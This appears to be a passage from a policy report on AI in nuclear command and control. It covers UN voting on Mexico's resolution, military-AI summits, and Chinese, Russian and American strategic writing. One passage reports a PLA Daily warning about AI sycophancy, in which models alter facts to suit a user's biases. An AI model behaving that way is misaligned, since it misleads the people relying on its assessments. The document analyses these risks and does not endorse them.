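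Egypt, by contrast, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". Mexico had begun consulting in July. If Egypt's account is right, the drafters made concessions without winning over any of the four.

On 3 November the American delegation added a more general reason, commenting on the nuclear resolutions as a whole, including the one on AI. It argued that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal to engage in serious arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It asked for nuclear resolutions to come up every two or three years instead of annually.

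The best guide to Russia's view is its earlier objection to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Mexico avoids that term in its text but asks governments to explain how they put human control into practice, and Russia's position is that each state should judge this for itself.

China's abstention is harder to explain. China may have objected to the request to publish and "operationalize" a policy, since it discloses less about its nuclear forces than the United States does and was then building an early-warning system. This is a guess based on China's interests, though it had little reason to object to the preamble, which took note of its own agreement with the United States. Another possibility is that China abstained to avoid both making a commitment and joining the four states that voted no.

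### Splitting the resolution into paragraphs

Before voting on the whole text, the committee voted separately on two paragraphs. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records the roll calls, which are fairly direct evidence of what each government disliked.

The first, in the preamble, lists technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations" (confident but false output), and warns that they could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It passed by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions. The second, which is procedural, put the subject on the next year's agenda. It passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

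A government that thought Mexico had exaggerated the danger but was happy to discuss it would oppose the paragraph on technical weaknesses and accept the agenda item. One that accepted the danger but did not want the Assembly to discuss it would do the reverse. Some delegations did treat the two questions differently. Belgium, Canada, Japan and Switzerland abstained on the technical paragraph and then voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Switzerland explained that the paragraph seemed to confuse general computer problems with those specific to AI and might overstate the risk. South Korea voted against the technical paragraph but only abstained on the agenda item.

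France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against both, and China abstained on both. Their votes therefore fit either explanation, or both at once. But the vote on the agenda item is still informative, because that paragraph only committed the Assembly to return to the matter. A vote against it cannot be based on any estimate of how dangerous AI is. Unlike the four, close American allies accepted that commitment.

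On the same day, the committee also voted on a broad disarmament resolution from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that campaigns for faster nuclear disarmament. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it and China abstained, as they did on AI. Anyone who knew how the five usually vote on such texts could have predicted the AI result without knowing anything about AI.

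All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own voted against the coalition's resolution but abstained on Mexico's AI resolution, which they evidently found milder. The four nuclear-weapon states that voted no may have seen the same difference, but it did not affect their votes.

RSIS (2026), an international studies school in Singapore, argued in January that the resolution had nevertheless created an important platform for talks on human control of nuclear command. That platform will be of little use if the governments with the relevant secrets stay away. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, was more cautious. It described the resolution as a step toward reducing risk, but one limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

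### The wider resolution on military AI

A separate resolution covers military AI as a whole. The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed it in 2024. In the 2025 version, the Assembly encouraged states to address both the "opportunities and challenges" of the technology and arranged three days of informal discussion in Geneva in 2026. It passed the Assembly by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. (Counts of the earlier committee vote differ slightly. Klare has 166 to 5, and Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, have 163 to 5.)

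The United States had supported the 2024 version, but in 2025 its delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Bjertén and Varella report that it also said any attempt to decide at the UN how AI develops would violate states' sovereignty and hold back innovation. The text required three days of informal talks, far short of centralised control, so the Americans were objecting to where the process might lead.

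Klare connects the reversal with President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. That is plausible, but in the same weeks the United States also forced votes on, and opposed, several texts on other subjects that the committee had been adopting by consensus, including one on preventing an arms race in space. It cast the only vote against a resolution on environmental rules in disarmament agreements, which 170 countries supported, according to the voting index kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme that publishes the *Monitor*. Because the United States voted no on so many subjects, the reversal is good evidence that the new administration dislikes UN processes, but weak evidence that American officials came to think military AI safer between one autumn and the next.

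France and Britain supported a UN discussion of military AI in general but opposed one about nuclear command, so they had no objection in principle to the Assembly dealing with AI weapons. They may have preferred the general text because it gives opportunities and challenges equal weight, which avoids their stated complaint about Mexico's text on nuclear command. They may also not want non-nuclear states to supervise nuclear command. The two governments have not published enough to show whether one or both explanations apply.

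China supported the general text, which committed it to nothing specific. Its support is consistent with its frequent argument that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI.

Russia voted no on both. It has long argued that talks on military AI belong in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an outcome. Russia seems to resist a majority vote on its armed forces, but it does not reject the Assembly as a place to discuss AI in general. In November 2026 it steered its own draft on AI governance through another committee after leaving out military uses, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports.

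### The summits and the Political Declaration

Outside the UN, governments have met three times at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit texts are voluntary, and each government decides whether to sign them.

The first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023 and produced a short "call to action" with few specifics. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the call. SIPRI has written that it did not, but press reports at the time counted China and the United States among some 60 supporters. The press reports are more likely to be right, because reporters at the summit treated China's support as news and repeated it when China declined to endorse the next text. The organisers' list of endorsing states would be better evidence than either.

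Whether China endorsed the 2023 call affects how to interpret its later behaviour. If it did, it was willing to support a vague Western-hosted text but stopped endorsing such texts as they became more detailed. If it did not, it has withheld its support from the start.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, backed a fuller "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not sign. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. France and the United Kingdom endorsed it, but China and the United States did not.

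The United States did not sign in A Coruña, which suggests that its votes in New York reflect an objection to any broad multilateral statement on military AI, rather than just to the UN itself. The summits are not UN meetings, nobody can enforce their texts, and the United States had helped to shape the first two. The same administration was willing to discuss human control with China alone at Shenzhen nine months later.

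Under President Biden, the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. In November 2023, it issued a revised version for other governments to join. More than 50 did, including France and Britain but not China or Russia. They made non-binding commitments to steps such as having senior officials oversee high-stakes uses, testing systems thoroughly, and being able to switch them off if they behave unexpectedly.

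The first version of the declaration contained the "informing and executing" promise on nuclear weapons, but the version that governments joined left it out. The United States could have spread the promise through its own text, in a forum it chose, but dropped it while negotiating with friendly countries. The objection could have come from those partners rather than from Washington, since a non-nuclear state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to sign a sentence about how to use them. In either case, agreeing on nuclear language was already difficult before Mexico's resolution and the Trump administration.

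### The 2026 conferences

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their review conference in New York in April and May 2026, five months after the Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control. Russia and the United States were among the states that had voted against that resolution, but both promised human control in their national reports, which was a small part of what the Assembly had asked for. Nothing published links either promise to the resolution, and both governments may have made them with the conference in mind.

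The sequence is still evidence against the view that the two voted no because they rejected human control, since both accepted the principle in their own documents. But neither described how it puts the principle into practice, which was the more demanding half of the Assembly's request.

States negotiate over autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to finish the elements of a possible agreement with a view to negotiating it. Russia and the United States voted no, and China abstained. A similar resolution a year earlier drew only three votes against, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty.

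China has called for a ban on only a narrow class of these weapons, which it terms "unacceptable". To fall in that class, a weapon must, among other things, be lethal, operate with no human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, and be able to learn and expand its own abilities. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and keep developing almost everything it now plans. France has favoured prohibiting weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the others. Britain has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

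The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a watered-down agreement to keep talking, and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. The conference's public report does not make clear whether binding negotiations will begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia and the United States had lost by 158 votes in the Assembly a year before, but the Geneva talks require consensus, so their resistance was enough to change the outcome. A state that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to prefer negotiating in Geneva.

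### Two readings of a "no"

A government might vote against human control of nuclear command because it thinks the risk is small, or because it objects to the forum, the wording or the prospect of outsiders examining its command system. The record suggests that such objections better explain the no votes of all four states, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The case is clearest for the United States. It changed its vote on military AI within a year of a change of president, citing sovereignty, opposed many unrelated texts at the same session, and then declined to sign a voluntary summit declaration. The evidence for Russia is also fairly consistent. Russia accepts the principle of human control in its own documents but resists others' definitions of it. France and Britain have signed almost everything else on the list, including three summit texts on the dangers of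 military AI, so a general lack of concern is an unlikely explanation for their one refusal, which came when the subject was nuclear weapons.

Some evidence still supports the low-risk reading. All four opposed the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses, and the Swiss comments show that a government with no nuclear weapons to protect could find it exaggerated. The four may believe that their own engineers and procedures can deal with such weaknesses. That would be natural for people who run these systems, and they would have good reason not to make their evidence public.

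A third possibility is that France, Britain and the United States consider the risk serious but worth taking. They complained that the text neglected the benefits of AI, and a government may accept a serious danger if it expects something valuable in return, such as earlier warning of an attack. The three would then differ from Mexico over how much risk is worth taking, even if they agree on how large the risk is. But the complaint was one sentence in a speech covering nine drafts, which cannot establish that they think this way. What they are willing to build is better evidence.

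China's abstentions are the least informative part of the voting record, because they could reflect concern, indifference, or a wish to let the other four take the criticism. Its vote for the general resolution on military AI shows only that it will support a UN discussion that does not constrain its own forces.

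## What Chinese and Russian strategists write

China's abstentions at the United Nations reveal little about which dangers it takes seriously, but Chinese officers and academics have published a great deal on military AI. Many fear that it will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles. English-language surveys cover less of the Russian literature. The Russian writers they do cover mostly describe AI as a race that Russia must not lose. Russian writers also have their own concept of deterrence, much older than AI, which could affect how Russia's military software interprets a crisis.

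### Who writes, and under what limits

In 2023 the European Leadership Network commissioned surveys of the Chinese and Russian literatures for the study in which Saltini compared the five states. Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan covered China, and the Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov covered Russia. Yuan wrote about the Chinese debate again in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026). The table lists some of the Chinese writers whose arguments appear below.

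| Writer | Background | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Wenjie and colleagues | Military: Air Force Early Warning Academy | Engineering journals, 2019 and 2020 | False alarms in warning satellites |
| Zhu Qichao | Military: National University of Defense Technology | *People's Tribune*, February 2025 | Dangers of AI weapons |
| Zhu Xiaoqian | Military: major general, Army Engineering University | *China Military Science*, 2026 | Faster command decisions |
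| Zhou Bo | Retired senior colonel, now at Tsinghua University | September 2024 | Nuclear forces on high alert |
| Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng | Academic: Tsinghua University | August 2018 | AI and nuclear retaliation |
| Zhang Dongdong | Academic: Dalian Maritime University | 2022 | AI and strategic stability |
| Lu Chuanying | Academic: former head of a centre on internet governance | *People's Tribune*, February 2025 | Opaque AI in nuclear control |

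Neither country allows a free debate on these subjects. Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces since 2022, and Chinese officers publish in outlets that the army or the Communist Party controls. Chinese writers can call American plans reckless but have to criticize Chinese plans indirectly, so they usually write about dangers that the United States creates.

People who read only English also depend on a small number of researchers to decide what to translate, and those researchers are more likely to pick a passage about nuclear war than one about spare parts. An article may also have no connection to policy. Academics need publications for promotion, and a general may be repeating the leadership's latest slogan or arguing for a bigger budget.

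Saalman points out that Western writing informs the Chinese academic analyses and that American systems feature prominently in Chinese technical papers. When a Chinese and an American author warn of the same danger, the Chinese author may have got the idea from the American, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the two countries reached the same view independently.

### The fear for mobile missiles

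Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng set out the main Chinese worry in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They argued that AI could upset deterrence just by making a country's retaliation less credible, even without making its whole nuclear force vulnerable. According to Saalman, they wrote that American work on tracking mobile missile launchers had made China and Russia more worried about their ability to retaliate.

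A mobile launcher is a large truck that survives by moving and hiding. Satellites may already photograph it, but someone has to find it among thousands of images and work out where it went next. A program that can search all the images quickly threatens the launcher even without new satellites.

An example with invented numbers shows why partial success matters. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and its enemy can find and destroy 30. The other 70 are far too many for missile defences to stop. If AI helps the enemy to find and destroy 90, only ten survive, and missile defences might intercept most of them. In the Chinese journal *Global Review* in 2025, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued, according to Yuan's summary, that American AI could both help to locate China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces and improve missile defence through better early warning, which together would upset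 the nuclear balance.

Long-range conventional weapons make this fear worse. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts expect advanced AI to improve a country's ability to disarm an opponent with such weapons. An American president might hesitate to order a nuclear first strike but be more willing to use conventional missiles against the same targets. Chen and Zhu had a similar concern about uncrewed weapons, which could give an attacker options with less risk to its own forces.

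They warned of the familiar pressures to fire early or build more weapons, but also warned that the resulting arms race could lead countries to deploy AI systems before they are safe.

Chen and Zhu also considered how a defender could respond. It could attack the enemy's detection equipment, mislead it with conventional deception, or use generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. A defender might use such fakes to make decoys look like missile trucks. Chen and Zhu recognised that these measures could themselves cause a war by accident. If China disabled an American satellite to hide its launchers, for instance, American officers might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

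Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government shares the academics' concern. Citing China's 2021 position paper at the United Nations, Yuan reports that China has proposed agreements in which countries would not use AI-enabled weapons to attack one another's strategic assets. Such agreements would protect the forces that Chen and Zhu worried about. They would also benefit China even if its officials did not expect AI to find its missiles, because the United States has more of the conventional weapons that could attack those missiles.

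Despite this pessimism, Yuan found that Chinese experts generally expect strategic stability to hold, because AI applications are still limited and nuclear states protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and building spares. The experts also see no clear sign that any nuclear-armed state intends to apply AI to the weapons themselves. They expect AI to have more effect on supporting systems, such as early warning and missile defence.

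### Missed attacks and false alarms

*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) makes an influential claim about Chinese views of early warning. After analysing 904 Chinese-language technical texts on AI, Saalman concluded that the work was mainly aimed at solving the problem of missed attacks. American military analysts worried more about false alarms.

China has reason for this fear because its nuclear force is small and it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If it failed to notice an attack, it could lose most of its weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States each had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, so either could probably have retaliated even after missing an attack.

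A government that fears missing an attack has reason to automate faster, while one that fears false alarms has reason to add checks, even if they take time. Each could think the other irresponsible.

Saalman's finding needs some caution. Engineers who design sensors in any country spend much of their time on faint or stealthy targets, so a collection of technical papers will contain many attempts to avoid missing them. The texts also date from 2018 or earlier, before China began building its large new missile silos. The silos could have pushed Chinese views either way, because they make timely warning more valuable, but missiles that are ready to fire on warning also make a false alarm more dangerous.

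Newer research supports part of her argument. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Richter and Tom (2026) looked at how Chinese specialists propose to prevent false alarms and found that they were well aware of the problem. Li Wenjie and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied which sources of radiation in space could trigger false alarms in an infrared satellite, then reviewed ways to suppress them. Another team proposed combining several scans of the same area so that a brief flicker would be less likely to be mistaken for a missile.

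These are all engineering solutions. Richter and Tom found almost no specific proposals for political or procedural safeguards, such as requiring a second office to confirm an alarm. They think the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may be reluctant to adopt rules that would slow its response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, calls for rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert but says very little about false alarms. In November 2025 the university praised an official at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

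That last example is suggestive, because an institution's praise shows its staff what it wants from them. But we cannot judge whether the measures the official removed were useful without knowing what they were.

Richter and Tom concentrate on the American rule that two different types of sensor must confirm an attack, which officers call dual phenomenology.

Chinese researchers are more interested in data fusion, in which a program combines readings from many sensors into a single judgement. Researchers linked to the army's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed one such system to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Fusion reduces the effect of random errors in any one sensor, and the system can keep working if a sensor fails.

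A fusion program can also hide how much of the evidence comes from one sensor. Suppose a satellite reports intense heat while the radar shows nothing clear. Under a rule that two sensors must agree, officers would treat the alarm as unconfirmed. A fusion program might combine the data into a high probability of attack, and its operators might not see that nearly all the evidence came from the satellite.

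Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor requirement. They give good reasons to think China values speed, but their conclusion depends heavily on the open literature not mentioning such a requirement. A government could keep the rule secret, and a fusion program could show each sensor's reading next to the combined result. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot be highly confident, and they would revise their view if Chinese texts began to describe fused data as only advisory, to propose separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or to discuss false alarms as a political problem.

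Some Chinese writers have already discussed more than engineering. In July 2021 an article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua's security centre, criticised President Biden's nuclear posture and warned that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers put their forces on higher alert. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's own plans too. Their reading is plausible, since the warning applies to any major power and a retired officer had good reason not to name his own country.

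Chinese specialists worry about false alarms. There is fairly good evidence that military engineers worry more about missed attacks, and weaker evidence that the academics and retired officers who write about strategy do too. Nothing published shows how the Central Military Commission, which would order a launch, weighs the two risks.

### Opaque programs, tampered data and less time

Academic writers tend to discuss AI's faults more openly than the engineers. Lu Chuanying, who formerly led a research centre on the international governance of cyberspace, wrote in February 2025 about AI in "critical national security facilities such as nuclear control systems". He argued that officials who cannot see how such a system reaches its conclusions may doubt it during an emergency, when they most need to decide. Saalman cites Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology and Zhang Dongdong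 of Dalian Maritime University for a broad set of Chinese concerns, including faster escalation, unclear accountability and accidental nuclear use.

Lu writes about a government's trust in its own AI, but other Chinese analysts worry about understanding an opponent's. Yuan explains that because neither side can see inside the other's AI, each would struggle to predict what that AI would recommend, which would make a crisis more uncertain for both.

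Tampering can make a program give a wrong answer even when it works as designed. Yuan describes Chinese concern that an enemy or a third party could contaminate an AI system's training data. For example, an attacker might add pictures of missile launchers labelled as ordinary lorries, so that the trained program overlooks real launchers. Enemies might also disguise their launchers or change the design to confuse a program trained on the old shape.

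China could benefit from the same weaknesses. Chen and Zhu suggested deception as one way to protect a country's retaliatory forces, and a country that relies on mobile missiles has good reason to want its opponent's image-recognition programs to fail. Chinese concern about tampered data therefore does not by itself show that China would support rules against tampering.

Chinese writers disagree about whether AI gives leaders more time to decide or less. Many of those Yuan surveyed fear that it will leave less time for decisions and so lead to miscalculation. But Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun wrote in *Foreign Affairs Review* in 2022 that AI in warning sensors could improve the data, help to separate real alarms from false ones and increase the time available. Both could be right, because faster analysis gives leaders more time only if the enemy does not also use AI to attack faster and commanders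 do not expect a quicker answer.

Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI for nuclear command and stress the need for human intervention. This matches China's official statements on human control, so they could safely say it in public whatever they thought privately. Their detailed technical objections are better evidence of what they think, because a writer who only wanted to support the official line would not need to explain how someone could corrupt a training set.

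### How AI might steady deterrence

Some Chinese academics also think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Chen and Zhu argued in their 2018 report that nuclear powers which mistrust each other struggle to guess one another's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. A government that could see its rival's bombers still on the ground, for example, would have less reason to assume that an attack was coming.

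Chen and Zhu also considered the dangers solvable. For instance, a country could strengthen its silos so that more missiles would survive an attack that AI had made more accurate. They suggested using AI to help inspect nuclear facilities under a disarmament agreement.

Zhang Dongdong made a similar case in 2022. According to Saalman, he argued that AI could strengthen arms control by making inspections of nuclear arsenals more efficient, and could reduce the risk of misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. He also argued that better autonomous vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons could reduce risk, a claim few Western advocates of arms control would accept.

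These authors think AI could either increase or reduce nuclear risk, so calling them a separate camp of optimists would be misleading. The report by Chen and Zhu is also one of the clearest statements of the fear for mobile missiles, and Saalman cites Zhang Dongdong among those who worry about AI and nuclear use.

Their hopeful and fearful arguments conflict over reconnaissance. The satellites and programs that could reassure China that an attack is not coming could also show the United States where China's missiles are. Reconnaissance reassures both sides only if each can still hide or otherwise protect enough weapons to retaliate. Chen and Zhu's suggestion of stronger silos partly answers this objection, because a strong enough silo can survive an attack even if its location is known. Stronger silos help less if AI also makes the attacking warheads more accurate.

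### Chinese officers on commanders and machines

Chinese officers mostly write about ordinary warfare, where their view of AI is more enthusiastic. The PLA's aim is "intelligentisation", a shift from forces connected by computer networks to forces that depend on AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as a top priority of Xi Jinping's and essential to the army's goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Chinese writers hope that AI will let China "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver might pass a faster car at a bend.

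*PLA Daily* has published both encouragement and warnings about military AI. In June 2022 it carried an article by Zhou Guohui and two co-authors on speeding up the use of AI in command. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from sycophancy, the tendency of some AI models to alter facts to suit the user's biases. For example, a general who believes the enemy is about to attack might ask a model for its assessment and get his own opinion back in more confident language.

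For years the newspaper has also told readers that AI cannot replace commanders. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the army may no longer be able to keep that promise. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous systems.

Some officers already want machines to make more decisions. According to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. In the same journal, a group from his university and the National University of Defense Technology preferred to combine human and machine decisions.

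Zhu Xiaoqian was writing about the battlefield, so his article is not a plan for nuclear weapons. But it shows that a serving general can publicly support more automation than the newspaper's slogan suggests. Habits formed in conventional units could also spread to nuclear ones, because the Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles and some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

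Chinese analysts themselves discuss a risk that such weapons create. If an enemy attacked a base, radar or communications network that served both conventional and nuclear forces, China might think its nuclear weapons were the target. Incoming weapons could cause the same confusion. In 2022 an expert wrote in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that nobody could tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carried a nuclear warhead, and that this might force countries to consider nuclear pre-emption. But Richter and Tom find that Chinese military writers discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly as a way to shoot them down, not as a trigger for a nuclear response.

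### Russia: a race with people in charge

Russian leaders have described AI development as a contest for power since at least September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told students that the country that led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge.

Later statements were more directly military. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), an article on AI and Russian deterrence by a British-based scholar, cites them. In 2021 Putin called for AI in decision support for "commanders at all levels", and his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, wanted to build it into future weapons. In December 2022, ten months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin asked for AI at every tier of military decision-making. Two years after the invasion began, he approved a new national AI strategy 40 pages longer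 than the 2019 version.

Zatsepina links these statements to the Soviet slogan "catch up and overtake", which helped to justify the Cold War arms build-up. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military whom she cites, finds that Russia already fears falling behind both China and the United States. Russian leaders also describe Western military AI as a direct threat to their country. If they believe this, they will see their own programmes as defensive, while Western governments see them as a reason to speed up their own work. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

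Public boasts are poor evidence of what Russian planners expect. Deputy defence minister Ruslan Tsalikov said in 2021 that Russia had enough potential to become a world leader in AI. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of falling behind, unless either the claim or the fear was insincere. Zatsepina accepts that such claims may be unrealistic but argues that the competitive attitude still matters. She is probably right, because a state that thinks it is losing a race is less willing to spend time on testing.

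Military researchers have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In 2021 a group from a Russian Defence Ministry centre that studies foreign military capabilities wrote that they wanted AI to analyse the changing political and military situation for decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, "leaving the final decision-making power to the relevant officials". Zatsepina takes the passage from Shakirov's survey.

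This is a firm statement that people should decide, but it gives the machine a large role. A program that analyses the whole political and military situation could influence whether a president thinks an attack is likely. Most proposals for AI in early warning give it a much narrower task, such as checking whether a bright spot on a satellite image is a missile.

Zatsepina reports a similar, broader finding from Shakirov. Russian military and political circles seem to agree that people should keep full control over nuclear use, but they still debate automating parts of early warning and of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). By Western accounts, Russia's Perimeter system combined human control with partial automation, automating much of the launch process but leaving the final act to a crew.

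Chinese and Russian writers both insist that humans make the decision, and both want machines to prepare it. The Chinese writers say more about how that preparation could go wrong, though this may be partly because English-language surveys cover many more Chinese texts than Russian ones.

### Deterrence as restraint

In Western theory, deterrence usually means threatening to respond so that an opponent decides not to attack. The Russian word for it, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar whom Zatsepina quotes, says the Russian term conveys proactive effort, and even pre-emption, more clearly than the English one.

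"Strategic deterrence" entered Russia's official military doctrine in 2010. The Defence Ministry's encyclopaedia defines it as a coordinated system of measures, some using force and some not, to keep another side from doing strategic damage. Russia can use these measures in both peacetime and war. The 2014 doctrine extended the concept beyond nuclear weapons to precision conventional weapons and information operations. Dmitri Trenin, a Russian foreign policy expert, wrote in 2024 that strategic deterrence also includes geopolitics, economics and cooperation with friendly states.

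Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine emphasises deterring an opponent by keeping it unsure about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. If NATO does not know which steps would bring a nuclear response, it may avoid many that would in fact be safe. The danger is that it will guess wrong and take a step that does bring one.

Russian military science has a related idea called reflexive control, which aims to influence an opponent's picture of the situation so that the opponent freely chooses what Russia wants. This requires knowing how the opponent collects information and makes decisions. For example, Russia might move a missile unit where satellites will see it, hoping that NATO will delay a weapons shipment to avoid escalation.

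Zatsepina contrasts this with a Western preference for transparency and mutual vulnerability. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the United States has also combined nuclear, conventional and economic measures, under the label "integrated deterrence", and like France and Britain, it has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Her account relies heavily on Western and Israeli specialists such as Adamsky, so it is partly an outside interpretation of Russian thought. But she supports it with Russian doctrine and officials' statements, and Russia's broad official definition of deterrence is not in dispute.

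### How the Russian concept could shape AI advice

Zatsepina focuses mainly on unintended escalation. One side takes a deliberate step that it considers limited, the other sees preparation for something larger, and both react. This can happen without any technical malfunction. She argues that AI could make it more likely by building each country's assumptions about deterrence into the software that interprets the other's behaviour.

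Her article takes its title from Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who argued that nuclear weapons make states cautious because their leaders can easily calculate the damage a nuclear war would do. Zatsepina argues that, under present conditions, more AI would not likewise bring more stability. Waltz's argument depends on leaders understanding what their opponents are doing, and she expects AI to worsen that understanding.

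One of her examples of human misunderstanding shows how this could work. Some Western analysts believed that Russia planned to use a small nuclear warhead in a regional war, expecting the United States to hold back because it had only larger ones to reply with. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, two specialists on the Russian military, found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their view, Russian planners expect American restraint because a regional war near Russia would matter less to the United States than to Russia.

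Suppose American engineers had built the mistaken theory into a decision-support program. If Russia moved small nuclear weapons during a crisis, the program might advise the president to deploy small American ones nearby. That would fill the supposed gap but would not change Russia's belief about which side cared more. Russian software might then report the deployment as preparation for a strike, even though both programs were working as their designers intended.

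People can make the same mistake without a computer, as the analysts did, but Zatsepina argues that AI would make such mistakes faster and make them harder to notice. Automation bias would discourage officers from questioning the advice, and if the program were opaque, they might never discover that its advice depended on a theory about Russia.

Software may not be worse in this respect. A human adviser's assumptions are also hard to inspect, and engineers can test a program on thousands of imaginary crises before anyone relies on it. They could also make it present two interpretations of the same move, one based on the Russian concept of deterrence and one on the American. But a military that wants quick and simple answers may not ask for a second interpretation.

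The argument also applies better to software that needs a theory of deterrence, such as a program that tries to assess why Russia has moved a missile brigade, than to software that identifies whether a radar echo is a warhead. The Defence Ministry researchers' 2021 proposal for AI to analyse the political and military situation would require such a theory. So would the tools that Bendett says Russian planners want, which would model how a crisis might develop and suggest options to senior leaders.

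Another risk is manipulation. A program that always responds to certain data in the same way could be easier to manipulate than a group of advisers, if an opponent learned how it worked. Russian strategists, who have studied this kind of manipulation for decades under the name "reflexive control", might then suspect that someone was feeding their own system false information, and could ignore a correct warning.

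Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear command system. She recommends more transparency and confidence-building between nuclear powers. Russia would find some of that hard to accept, because its doctrine treats an opponent's uncertainty as useful. If Russia explained how its software interprets a crisis, NATO could more easily avoid a dangerous mistake, but it would also learn which moves Russia considers harmless.

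## What American, British and French strategists write

American, British and French authors can openly criticise their own governments' nuclear plans, which Chinese and Russian officers cannot. The American debate is large and includes retired generals and scientists at the weapons laboratories. A small group of specialists does most of the writing in Britain, and hardly anyone in France publicly discusses AI in nuclear command.

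Most published opinion on AI in nuclear systems is negative. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an American journal article, describes a search for works since 2022 that mention both subjects. Most of the several hundred results were sceptical because of the risk of escalation. The search relied on a chatbot and left out writing by the US military or about its views, which one would expect to be more enthusiastic.

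### The American argument about warning time

In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send an order. They wrote that the United States might therefore need an AI system with responses chosen in advance. As written, their proposal went further than the Soviet Perimeter system, which left the final launch to a crew.

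Depp and Scharre, both at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejected the idea of a dead hand in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). They preferred to strengthen the American second-strike force, because a president who is sure that enough weapons will survive an attack has less need to hurry. They thought existing policy already ruled out a dead hand but wanted the government to say so explicitly.

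Their answer addresses the survival of the weapons better than the survival of the people who command them. Surviving submarines are of little use if a surprise attack kills everyone who could order them to fire. The United States has other protections against that, including a line of presidential succession and airborne command posts, none of which requires a machine to choose the response.

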